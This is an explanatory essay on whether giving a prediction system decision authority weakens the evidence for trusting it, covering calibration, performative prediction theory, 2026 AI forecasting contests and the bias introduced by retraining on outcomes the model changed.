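# Does Giving an AI Advisory System Authority Erode the Knowledge That Justified It?

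## What knowledge justifies giving a system authority?

An advisory system gives predictions or recommendations that someone else may follow or ignore. Banks use such systems to estimate who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to estimate which patients will return soon after discharge. They range from formulas with a few inputs to large AI models. An organisation often begins by treating the output as one opinion among several and later lets it determine more of the decision, usually because the system has proved accurate, people can check it, and its reports seem sincere. Researchers in several fields, including machine learning, medical statistics, economics and the study of how people work with automation, have examined whether those reasons still hold once the system has authority.

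Suppose a hospital buys software that estimates each general-ward patient's chance of serious deterioration within a day. For six months, the software runs without doctors seeing its scores, and they treat patients as they always have. The hospital then compares the scores with what happened, finds a good match, and starts using the scores to decide who gets a place in intensive monitoring. High-scoring patients now receive different care because of their scores, but the hospital tested the software only while the scores had no effect on care.

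The test was still worth running because it shows how ill the high-scoring patients became under ordinary care, which the hospital needed to know before changing anything. But it gives no information about whether closer monitoring helps those patients, or whether nurses will keep noticing patients the score misses.

### Degrees of authority

A system's authority is the degree to which its output determines what happens. At the lowest level, the output is optional advice, and the doctor who sees the score may disregard it without explanation. At a higher level, the output is a default, so the monitoring place goes to the highest-scoring patient unless a doctor overrides the choice. At the highest level, the software assigns the place automatically, without anyone reviewing the assignment first.

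Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, formalizes the step from prediction to decision, which makes these degrees easier to see. A model takes what is known about a person, X, and produces Ŷ, an estimate of an outcome Y that nobody can know yet. A decision rule then turns Ŷ into a decision D. The simplest rule is a threshold τ: D = 1 if Ŷ is greater than τ, and D = 0 otherwise. For the hospital, D = 1 means the patient gets a monitoring place, and τ might be a 20 percent risk.

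A hospital can move from treating a model's score as advice to acting on it automatically without changing the model. The move changes who applies the rule and how much room they have to depart from it. The silent test compared Ŷ with Y, but it did not show where to set the threshold τ, which depends on how many places the hospital has and how much worse it is to miss a sick patient than to monitor a well one. Doctors who treat the score as advice make that judgement case by case, whereas a hospital that automates the decision makes it in advance. The model's accuracy figures cannot justify the hospital's choice of threshold.

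A system's official authority can also differ from its real authority. Baumann describes loan officers who present decisions that algorithms have largely determined. The officer is still the decision-maker on the organisation chart. If nobody uses the override, the system might be excellent, or staff might have no time to disagree with it, and a manager cannot tell which from the override rate alone.

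### What the evidence consists of

The justifying evidence consists of the test results, human checks and reasons for trust that supported giving the system authority. In the hospital, this evidence has four parts.

The most visible knowledge is of the system's accuracy on past cases, which here comes from the six months of comparison. Giving the system authority might weaken this knowledge because decisions that follow the score change some outcomes and prevent the hospital from observing others.

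A second part of the justification is having people who can spot the system's errors. A test covers only the cases that came up during it, but an experienced nurse can notice that a low-scoring patient looks grey and is breathing badly, even if the software's inputs don't include those signs. Giving the system authority might weaken this check, because people who stop making a judgement get less practice at it. This concern motivates studies of deskilling (losing the ability to do a task unaided after relying on a system that does it). In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) similarly argues that much of the value of a scenario exercise lies in the thinking that experts and decision makers do together, which they miss if they get the number from a machine.

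Another justification is reason to think the reports are sincere, meaning that the output reflects the best available estimate and nobody has bent it to obtain a particular decision. This matters most where outcomes arrive late or never. Giving the system authority might weaken this justification, because people have more to gain from distorting a report that decides something. They can distort the inputs as well as the model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a patient who knows that "high-risk" people receive extra follow-up care and exaggerates symptoms in the discharge interview. The patient had no such incentive while the score was invisible.

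The last part is outside bodies that can withdraw the system's authority, such as a regulator or the hospital's own board. They are a reason to trust the system even when they do nothing, because they limit how long a bad system can stay in place. Giving the system authority might weaken them, because an institution that has reorganised its staff and budget around a system finds it harder to accept that the system should be removed.

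These parts can partly compensate for one another. If the outcome data become hard to interpret, skilled staff may still notice that something is wrong, and if staff lose the skill, outside auditors may find the problem. The worrying case is when a single grant of authority weakens several parts at once.

### How accuracy is measured

Suppose the silent test covered 1,000 patients and the hospital counted as "flagged" everyone above the threshold. The figures are invented.

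| | Deteriorated | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of deteriorating patients whom the score flagged, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Specificity is the share of stable patients whom it did not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90 percent. Lowering the threshold catches more deteriorating patients but causes more false alarms among stable ones. The overall share of correct answers, 890 of 1,000, is much less informative than it looks, because a rule that flagged nobody would get 900 right.

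Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the outcome above those that do not. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who stayed stable, with ties counting half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If the hospital kept only the flags and discarded the finer scores, the table would yield 90,000 pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who stayed stable. Of these, 64,800 would be in the right order, 1,800 in the wrong order and 23,400 tied, giving an AUROC of 0.85.

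Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the 170 flagged patients, 80 (47 percent) deteriorated. If the score gave those 170 patients an average risk of 47 percent, it was calibrated for the group as a whole. An average of 75 percent would have badly overstated the danger. A model can be calibrated without ranking patients well, and vice versa. For example, halving every stated risk would ruin the calibration but keep the ranking the same, so the AUROC would not change.

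Which property matters depends on what authority the hospital plans to give the system. If the system will fill ten monitoring places with the ten sickest patients, it only has to rank patients well. If it will automatically assign monitoring to everyone above a 20 percent risk, its estimates have to be accurate, so that about 20 percent of patients given a 20 percent risk have the predicted outcome. A system that was good enough as advice, because doctors discounted its alarming numbers, may not be good enough to act on those numbers directly.

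All these figures describe the patients they were measured on. A distribution shift is a change between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it now receives. Fybish and Susnjak separate shifts with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from shifts caused by the model's own use. A system for triage (sorting patients by urgency) may change which patients arrive and when, while the same symptoms still indicate the same illness. The shift is more awkward for a model that predicts readmission, because if a high-risk prediction triggers follow-up care and the care works, the features that used to be associated with readmission no longer are.

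### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

"The system got worse after we started relying on it" can describe at least three different situations, and they call for different responses.

In the simplest case, accuracy falls. For example, the hospital opens a new kidney unit, and the score ranks kidney patients poorly. The errors are real, and the hospital can find them and retrain the model if it can still see outcomes that the score did not influence.

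In another, accuracy can no longer be measured. Suppose that in the first 1,000 patients after automation the score again flags 170 people, but only 40 of them deteriorate, while the unflagged group again has 20 deteriorations among 830. Measured sensitivity has dropped from 80 percent to 67 (40 of 60), and fewer than a quarter of the flagged patients now deteriorate. The monitoring may have prevented 40 deteriorations, in which case the score is as good as before. Or the flagged patients may have been less ill this time and the monitoring had no effect. Both explanations fit the same four counts. To choose between them, the hospital would have to know what would have happened to the flagged patients under ordinary care, which it stopped giving them when it handed the decision to the score.

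The third situation is the most dangerous because measured accuracy holds, or even rises, while results for people get worse. Fybish and Susnjak's example is a model that predicts death. A high predicted risk can lead a clinical team to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can itself cause the death. Such a model might give almost no chance of survival to ten patients, six of whom would die even with full treatment. If the team withdraws treatment from all ten and they all die, the share of correct predictions in this group rises from 60 to 100 percent, and no accuracy statistic computed from those records would reveal that four of the patients would have survived with full treatment.

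An accurate model can also produce bad results if it predicts the wrong thing. Baumann cites a widely used American algorithm that was meant to find patients with high medical needs but used healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. As a result, fewer Black patients received support. A model of this kind could pass a test against cost data and still send help to the wrong people, so a claim that a model is accurate always needs to specify what it predicts.

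### The forecasting record of 2026

AI systems that forecast world events now have an advisory record strong enough that people may want to give them authority. Much of that record comes from Metaculus, a platform where people and AI systems give probabilities for future events and are scored once the answers are known. In its seasonal Metaculus Cup, top humans and AIs compete on about fifty questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an article from July 2026, lists among them who would win the Nepali elections and whether the United States would attack Iran. In the cup that had just finished, humans took the first two places and an AI came third. In September AI systems took the top two places, according to the news agency AFP, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) noted that no AI had won the cup before.

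With some fifty questions, luck plays a large part in who wins. A separate Metaculus comparison is more informative about the size of the gap. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20.03 points. An official who hears that "AI forecasts as well as experts" would want to know which AI was tested, because the near-tie holds only for the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals finished above every individual bot.

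ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, supports the same conclusion. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for the typical superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of prediction) and 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, on a scale where 50 is the score for giving every event even odds and 100 is the score for being always certain and always right. He explains that a forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9 percent chance to each of a set of events that all happen and a 31.1 percent chance to each of a set that all fail to happen. That forecaster would have perfect discrimination but poor calibration, which the single score would hide. The comparison also depends on a statistical adjustment, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. The institute's own *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*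 warns that this extrapolation "grows less reliable over time".

Together, these results are good evidence that the best AI systems forecast about as well as very skilled people on the kind of question used in the contests. Policymakers also need answers to other kinds. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes traditional questions (will the Democrats win?) from conditional ones (if they win, how likely is a stock market crash?) and causal ones (would their winning make a crash more likely?). The last two differ because a bad economy might help the Democrats win and then persist, making a crash more likely after a win that did not cause it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote and found them significantly worse at these than at traditional ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement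 and still placed AI below top superforecasters.

Forecasters with a good general record can also do badly in a particular field. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. One such miss is weak evidence, since events with a 5 percent chance should sometimes happen, but missing in the same direction every year is harder to attribute to chance. Some of the experts Alexander mentions doubt that there is a problem, however.

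Even a flawless record on all these questions would not remove the hospital's difficulty. Nothing suggests that US officials consulted the contest entries before deciding what to do about Iran, so the forecasts apparently did not affect the outcome, just as the hidden risk scores did not affect what happened to the patients. If the White House had treated a high probability of war as a reason to send negotiators, the forecast would have influenced whether war broke out. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised this difficulty about public forecasts in 1928.

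Part of the problem can be studied by experiment in *Freeciv*, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it because researchers can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and watch what follows, which is impossible in the real world. They can therefore score causal forecasts directly. To test authority as well, they would need to show the forecast to a player who acts on it, then replay the same game with the forecast hidden.

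## Can a prediction stay accurate once people act on it?

Morgenstern thought that a prediction could not stay accurate once people acted on it. *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), a history of American economic forecasting, describes how he wrote a book on the subject during a stay at Harvard and published it in Austria in 1928. He thought the economy too complex for the regular patterns that the Harvard Economic Service claimed to find in it. He also argued that, even with better data, any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". If a respected institute announces that wheat will be expensive next autumn, farmers plant more wheat and the price falls.

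Morgenstern illustrated the problem with Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, who each try to guess what the other will do, knowing that the other is guessing too. If someone tells Holmes where Moriarty expects him to go, Holmes has a reason to go somewhere else. Morgenstern considered this paradox insoluble and thought it would be worse in a real economy, which has far more than two people.

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, he thought a forecast's effect depended on the forecaster's authority and reach, and would differ between a monopoly forecast and several competing ones. People's reactions can make a forecast more accurate or less accurate. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a film and displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. But if a navigation service predicts an empty road, drivers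 fill it.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon made a similar argument about election polls the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones, which can change events. They asked whether a forecaster could allow for people's reaction in advance and publish a number that would be correct once they had reacted.

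The hospital's risk score gives a simple case, again with invented figures. Suppose the software assigns one score to a group of similar patients, 60 percent of whom deteriorate under ordinary care. Once nurses can see the score, they watch the group more closely the higher it is, and each 10 points of predicted risk prevents 5 deteriorations per 100 patients. If ŷ is the forecast and y the share who then deteriorate,

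y = R(ŷ) = 0.6 − 0.5ŷ.

The software's forecast of 60 percent was accurate in the silent test, when nobody saw it. Once the nurses see that forecast, only 30 percent of the patients deteriorate. If the software forecasts 40 percent instead, the nurses respond less strongly and 40 percent of the patients deteriorate, as forecast (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4).

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that some forecast will stay accurate after publication whenever the outcome is bounded and responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. To prove this for a single quantity between 0 and 1, let R(ŷ) be the outcome when the forecast ŷ is published, and let g(ŷ) = R(ŷ) − ŷ. Because the outcome always lies between 0 and 1, g is at least zero at a forecast of 0 and at most zero at a forecast of 1. If R is continuous, so is g, and g must therefore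 equal zero at some forecast from 0 to 1. That forecast comes true when published, because R(ŷ) = ŷ. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

This refutes the claim that public forecasts must fail, but it doesn't tell a forecaster which number to publish. To calculate the 40 percent, the hospital would have to know the function R, meaning both what the nurses' attention achieves and how seriously they take the score. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, makes this objection to the 1954 model. The correct forecast depends on how much the public believes it, so one might exist without any forecaster ever learning what it is. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 extension of the model to farm prices that adjust from season to season. In that version, the price reaches equilibrium if the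 public forecast is perfect and otherwise never does.

Palacio-Vera's own model gives more reason for optimism in some situations. It includes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam, and "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If a good share of people are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible wherever a correct private one is, even when the forecaster does not know how many people believe it. If nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, it can come true even where no correct private forecast was possible, as when a bank run happens only because depositors trusted the forecaster who predicted it.

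Uncertainty weakens the 1954 result further. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) studied markets in which the forecast has to be statistically correct. Jordan found that, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

### Finding the forecast by retraining

Organisations usually refit the model to the latest outcomes instead of trying to work out R. In the example, the hospital publishes a forecast of 60 percent, sees 30 percent of patients deteriorate, and publishes 30 percent next time. The nurses then relax somewhat, and 45 percent deteriorate. The next forecasts are 45, 37.5 and 41.25 percent. Each forecast is half as far from 40 as the one before, on the opposite side, so the forecasts settle at 40 percent even though nobody has worked out R.

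If the nurses respond three times as strongly, then y = 0.6 − 1.5ŷ, with outcomes kept between 0 and 1. A forecast of 24 percent would still be correct, because 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.24 = 0.24, but retraining does not lead to it.

| Round | Forecast (coefficient 0.5) | Outcome | Forecast (coefficient 1.5) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 45% | 0% | 60% |
| 3 | 45% | 37.5% | 60% | 0% |
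| 4 | 37.5% | 41.25% | 0% | 60% |

In the right-hand columns, the score is as wrong as possible in every round, and each retraining reverses the error. A manager who saw only these records might conclude that the software was useless, although the software and the patients are the same as in the left-hand columns.

The coefficient can be read as the amount of authority the score has, although it also depends on how well the treatment works. Suppose the coefficient is 1.5 when the hospital automates its full monitoring protocol. If the score is instead optional advice and nurses provide a third of the extra care that the protocol prescribes, the coefficient is 0.5. It reaches the boundary of 1 when staff carry out two-thirds of the protocol. If the treatment were useless, the coefficient would be zero even if the score had complete authority, and the score's forecasts would stay as accurate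 as they were in the silent test.

When the forecast is correct, 40 percent of patients deteriorate under the weaker response and 24 percent under the stronger one, so giving the score more authority helps patients, provided that the hospital can find the correct forecast. It could do so by moving the forecast only halfway toward each new outcome. It would then publish 60, 30, 22.5 and 24.4 percent, and soon settle at 24. This works because a higher forecast leads to fewer patients deteriorating. If a higher forecast instead led to more patients deteriorating, with a coefficient of 1.5, each error would grow even with half-steps, until the forecast reached 0 or 100 percent.

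Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculated how much error a model gains by ignoring the effect of forecasts on outcomes. They considered a developer who fits a model to outcomes recorded while one system was in use and tests it while another is in use. If forecasts change outcomes linearly, the extra squared error is the square of the effect's coefficient times the average squared difference between the two systems' forecasts, so tripling the coefficient makes the extra error nine times as large. They treat the strength of the effect as something that machine learning practitioners cannot influence, but the organisation that deploys the system often can, because it decides how far staff must follow the output.

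### The general theory of retraining

Real models have many inputs and adjustable numbers, called parameters, and people may respond by changing their behaviour as well as their outcomes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to this case in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their framework uses a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that would result from using the model with parameters θ. In the hospital example, θ is the forecast for the group, and D(θ) is a population in which a share 0.6 − 0.5θ of patients deteriorate. In lending, D(θ) would also cover applicants who change their finances so that the bank's model rates them as safer.

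The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Z is one person's record, including the outcome, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly the model did on that record. A silent test can be a poor guide to performative risk. The hospital, for example, published a prediction of 60 percent and then observed 30 percent.

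A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that its use produces, so retraining it on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each candidate is judged on the data that its own use would produce. The 40 percent forecast is stable but not quite optimal, for a reason discussed below.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

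ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is a limit on how much the data change when the model changes: if two models differ by some amount, the data they produce differ by at most ε times that amount. The difference between two sets of data is measured as the smallest average distance the records in the first set must move to turn it into the second. In the example, raising the forecast by 10 points moves the deterioration rate by 5 points, so ε is 0.5.

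The constant γ measures strong convexity, meaning the loss curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount as the model moves away from its best fit. Such a loss has a clear low point, which a slight change in the data cannot shift far. The constant β measures smoothness. When β is small, a slight change to a record changes the slope of the loss only slightly. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the limit on ε is 1, which is why the process settled with a coefficient of 0.5 but not with 1.5.

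The proof compares two models that start a distance d apart. Using them produces two sets of data that differ by at most εd. By smoothness, the slopes of the loss on the two sets then differ by at most βεd, and by strong convexity the models that best fit each set are at most βεd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is less than 1, retraining brings the models closer together. Repeated retraining moves every starting model toward the same point, and each round multiplies its distance from that point by at most εβ/γ. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce an initial distance of 20 points to about 0.02.

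Convergence can fail if any one of these assumptions doesn't hold. In one counterexample from Perdomo and colleagues, the loss is a straight line in θ, with θ between −1 and 1, so it is lowest at one end of that range. A tiny change in the data moves the model from −1 to 1, the new model shifts the data back, and θ alternates between the two values forever, however small ε is. So even when the model has only a weak influence on the data, convergence can fail if the fitting method overreacts to small changes.

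### Weaker assumptions, and cut-offs

Most systems affect only some of the data they learn from. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), a share α of the data comes from sources the model does not influence, and the remaining 1 − α responds to it. The condition for convergence becomes ε < γ/((1 − α)β), which is easier to meet as the responding share falls. Lee and Zrnic have in mind outside forces such as seasons and markets, but the same condition applies to a hospital where only some wards use the score. If the coefficient is 1.5 in those wards, retraining on the pooled records from all wards converges when fewer than two-thirds of the patients are in wards that use the score.

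The outside forces can also move the stable model while the hospital is still approaching it. Lee and Zrnic show that the total excess error from retraining has an upper bound that grows with how far the stable model moves. Slow drift adds little error, but rapid drift can make last month's data a bad guide to this month, and no limit on the score's authority would prevent that.

Other researchers have relaxed the assumptions about the model. Strong convexity in the parameters describes neural networks poorly, since many parameter settings can give the same predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Mofakhami and colleagues that measures sensitivity by how much the predictions change instead of the parameters. Retraining then converges without convexity in the parameters. The two also cite extensions to populations that remember earlier models and to several organisations retraining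 at once. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the basic theory assumes people react to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Nurses who have watched the score swing between 0 and 60 percent would probably stop trusting it, which would lower the coefficient.

Cut-offs are a more serious problem for systems with a lot of authority. A nurse who treats a score as advice can respond a little more to a score of 21 percent than to one of 19. An automatic rule that assigns monitoring above 20 percent gives it to the first patient and not the second. Suppose that 10 percent of a group of patients deteriorate with monitoring and 60 percent without it. If the forecast for the group is above 20 percent, 10 percent deteriorate, and if it is 20 percent or less, 60 percent do. No forecast is correct, and retraining alternates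 between forecasts of 60 and 10 percent. The 1954 proof does not apply because the outcome jumps at the cut-off, and the retraining theorem does not apply because no finite ε describes a jump.

Automating a decision can therefore raise the coefficient and also replace a gradual human response with an abrupt one. The guarantees above do not cover abrupt responses.

### Learning and steering

Even where retraining converges on a stable model, that model may not be the most accurate one available. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this is hard to notice because an organisation can check stability using only the data it already has, by refitting the model and seeing whether anything changes. Checking that the model is optimal would require knowing what data every alternative would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, in which people hear nothing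 that challenges their beliefs.

They also split performative risk into two parts. If φ is the model now in use and θ a possible replacement,

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. The first term is the replacement's error on people as they behave today, and reducing it is ordinary learning. The bracket is the change in error that comes from people behaving differently under the new model. Reducing that part is what they call steering.

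Steering can pay because some people are easier to predict than others. If a share y of a group has the outcome and the forecast is ŷ, the average squared error is

y(1 − y) + (y − ŷ)².

The second part is zero when the forecast matches the outcome. The first part depends only on the group. It is largest when half the group has the outcome and zero when all or none do. A system that can influence the outcome can lower its error by pushing the group toward either extreme, even if its forecasts become less correct.

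Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of a group that defaults is y = 0.3 + 0.6ŷ, where ŷ is the bank's forecast. If the bank first forecasts 30 percent and then repeatedly updates its forecast to match the latest default rate, the forecast rises to 48 percent, then 58.8, and eventually settles at 75. That forecast is perfectly calibrated, since 75 percent of the group do default, and its average squared error is 0.1875. If the bank forecast 100 percent instead, 90 percent would default. The forecast would be 10 points too high, but its average squared error would be only 0.1.

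In the formula, a forecast of 100 percent does worse on the borrowers as they are now, with an error of 0.25, but the additional defaults it causes reduce that error by 0.15, to 0.10. A developer who compared the two models in live use by squared error alone would therefore choose the one that causes more defaults.

The same arithmetic can favour the people concerned. In the hospital with a coefficient of 1.5, the correct forecast of 24 percent has a squared error of 0.182. The lowest possible error, 0.144, comes from forecasting about 34 percent, which alarms the nurses so much that only 9 percent deteriorate. Overstating the risk makes the patients more predictable by keeping them well, while overstating it at the bank makes the borrowers more predictable by bankrupting them. Squared error falls in both cases, so a fall in squared error cannot distinguish them. (It also gives a forecaster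 who is paid for accuracy a reason to exaggerate.)

Steering outcomes can improve accuracy only slightly when the sensitivity, ε, is low. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. In the hospital example, the stable forecast is 40 percent and the optimal forecast is 42.5 percent when the coefficient is 0.5. When the coefficient is 1.5, they are 24 percent and about 34 percent. Steering can improve accuracy more when the score has more authority.

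Finding the optimal model is usually harder than finding a stable one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, identified a condition under which performative risk has a single minimum that an ordinary downhill search will reach. Part of the condition is that ε is below γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. The bank's coefficient of 0.6 falls between the two limits, so retraining converges, but performative risk keeps falling as the forecast rises to 100 percent. A bank that only retrains will stop at 75 percent and never discover that higher forecasts have lower error in use. A bank that tries different models and keeps whichever has the lowest error in use will move toward 100 percent, even if no one intended it.

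How much an organisation can gain by steering depends on its power over people as well as on its model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define performative power as the largest average change in people's data that a firm could cause by choosing among a given set of actions. Under suitable conditions, the possible gain from steering is at most a constant times this power. In a simple market model, a monopolist has the most power, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none, because people can leave. An applicant who gets a bad forecast from one bank may be able to try another, but a patient already in hospital usually can't choose a different risk score.

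### Accuracy is always achievable

The hospital with an automatic cut-off at 20 percent does have a correct forecast if the software may randomize. Suppose it gives a randomly chosen fifth of the group a score of exactly 20 percent, which does not trigger monitoring, and gives everyone else 20.1 percent, which does. Of every 100 patients, 20 go unmonitored and 12 of them deteriorate. The other 80 are monitored and 8 of them deteriorate, so the total is 20 in 100, almost exactly as forecast.

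Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a learner can always find a predictor that matches outcomes after people have reacted to it, however they react, using a practical amount of data and computation. The match holds overall and within many groups and forecast ranges that the learner specifies beforehand, a property known as multicalibration. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had assumed continuity and shown only that a correct forecast exists. Perdomo's theorem doesn't require continuity, and it provides a method for finding the predictor.

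Before forecasting each case, the algorithm adds up its past errors for each possible value, giving more weight to cases and forecasts similar to the present one. It then publishes a value at which those weighted errors cancel out. If outcomes in similar cases have exceeded the forecasts, the next forecast moves up. After n cases, the learner keeps all n prediction rules the algorithm used and picks one at random for each new person. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many cases.

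"Always" holds only under certain conditions. Outcomes must lie within a bounded range. Forecasts may change outcomes but not the features that the model takes as inputs, so the result doesn't cover patients who exaggerate their symptoms to get a higher score. Each person's outcome may depend on that person's features and forecast, but not on anyone else's forecast. A hospital with ten monitoring places violates this condition, because one patient's high score can take a place from another patient. The way people react to forecasts must also stay the same over time, and the learner has to observe it by issuing forecasts that affect real people.

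Whether a forecast counts as accurate also depends on the test. In the cut-off example, 60 percent of patients with a score of exactly 20 deteriorate, compared with 10 percent of those with a score of 20.1, so an auditor who checked the two scores separately would find both badly wrong. The algorithms Perdomo uses guarantee accuracy on tests that vary continuously with the forecast, which treat nearly equal scores almost alike.

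In this example, making the forecast accurate harms patients. If the hospital gave everyone a score of 20.1 percent, it would monitor the whole group and only 10 percent would deteriorate, so the forecast would be about twice the true rate. To make the forecast correct, the hospital has to withhold monitoring from a fifth of the patients, and twice as many patients in the group deteriorate.

Perdomo's example shows that a predictor can pass these tests with almost the worst error possible in its setting. In the example, an event's chance is 1 percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 percent or less, and 1 point below it otherwise. A predictor that mixes equally between 50 percent and a value just above it passes every test that is continuous in the forecast, but its squared error is about 0.25, no better than forecasting a coin toss. Forecasting 0 percent would give the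 event a 1 percent chance, and forecasting 100 percent would give it a 99 percent chance, so either forecast would have a squared error of only 0.01.

Perdomo also proved that, for yes-or-no outcomes, predictors that are multicalibrated in this sense are performatively stable. Online calibration therefore leads to stability, not optimality, and like retraining, it collects no data on what a different forecast would have caused. Even optimality would not settle what to do if the loss measures only predictive error. The two extreme forecasts in Perdomo's example are equally accurate, but one makes the event very unlikely and the other makes it almost certain, and anyone would prefer the first if the event were a patient's death.

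Morgenstern was therefore wrong that a forecast must fail once people accept it, at least under the conditions of these theorems. An advisory system can have much authority and still be accurate. But before the hospital gave the score authority, a match between forecasts and outcomes was evidence about how ill the patients were. Afterwards, it was evidence that the forecasts and the staff's reactions had come to agree. They can agree where 24 percent of patients deteriorate or where 75 percent of borrowers default, so the match cannot show whether the score does any good.

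## What happens when a system is retrained on outcomes it has changed?

Once staff give extra care to the patients a model flags as high-risk, the hospital's records show how ill those patients became with that care, not how ill they would have become without it. If the hospital retrains the model on those records without accounting for the extra care, the new model may rate dangerous cases as safe because similar patients did well after the old model flagged them and staff treated them.

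Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 patients share a pattern of symptoms and test results, and 60 of them would deteriorate under ordinary care. The hospital's model correctly estimates their risk at 60 percent. Staff treat everyone whose estimated risk is above 40 percent, so they treat all 100. The treatment halves the risk, and only 30 deteriorate. Another 30 would have deteriorated without treatment, and their records now combine the dangerous pattern with a good outcome. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) calls this a label inversion, because using the model has changed the label, or recorded outcome.

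If the hospital retrains on the latest records, the new model estimates a risk of 30 percent for the pattern, so staff stop treating these patients, and 60 of the next 100 deteriorate. The estimate then alternates, as it did with the automatic cut-off for monitoring. Keeping the older records slows this cycle without ending it:

| Period | Estimate from latest records | Patients who deteriorate | Estimate from all records so far | Patients who deteriorate |
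|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (silent test) | – | 60 | – | 60 |
| 2 | 60% | 30 | 60% | 30 |
| 3 | 30% | 60 | 45% | 30 |
| 4 | 60% | 30 | 40% | 60 |
| 5 | 30% | 60 | 45% | 30 |
| 6 | 60% | 30 | 42% | 30 |
| 7 | 30% | 60 | 40% | 60 |

After the silent test, a hospital that retrains its model on only the latest records withholds treatment every second period, and an average of 45 patients in 100 deteriorate. If it retrains on all the records, it withholds treatment every third period, and the average is 40. If it keeps the original model, the average is 30.

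The 30 percent estimate correctly describes patients who receive the treatment. The mistake is to compare it with a threshold that the hospital chose for untreated risk. Liley and colleagues call this kind of update "naive model replacement" in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020). The bias arises whenever staff intervene after the model has read a patient's data but before the hospital records the outcome, which is the usual order in healthcare.

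Hospitals can't avoid the problem by never retraining a model, because patients and treatments also change for reasons unrelated to the model. During the first wave of COVID-19, patterns of sepsis alerts changed so much that one hospital temporarily turned its alerts off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

### The intensive-care simulation

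Vaid and colleagues used records of 130,000 intensive-care patients from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to estimate how much damage label inversion could do. In their main retraining experiment, they divided the Boston records into ten periods of equal length, trained a model on one period to predict death after admission to intensive care, and applied it to the next period. Then they changed some of the recorded deaths to survivals, as if staff had responded to the model's alerts and saved those patients, and retrained the model on data that included the changed records. The assumed share of correct alerts that saved a patient ranged from 0 to 75 percent.

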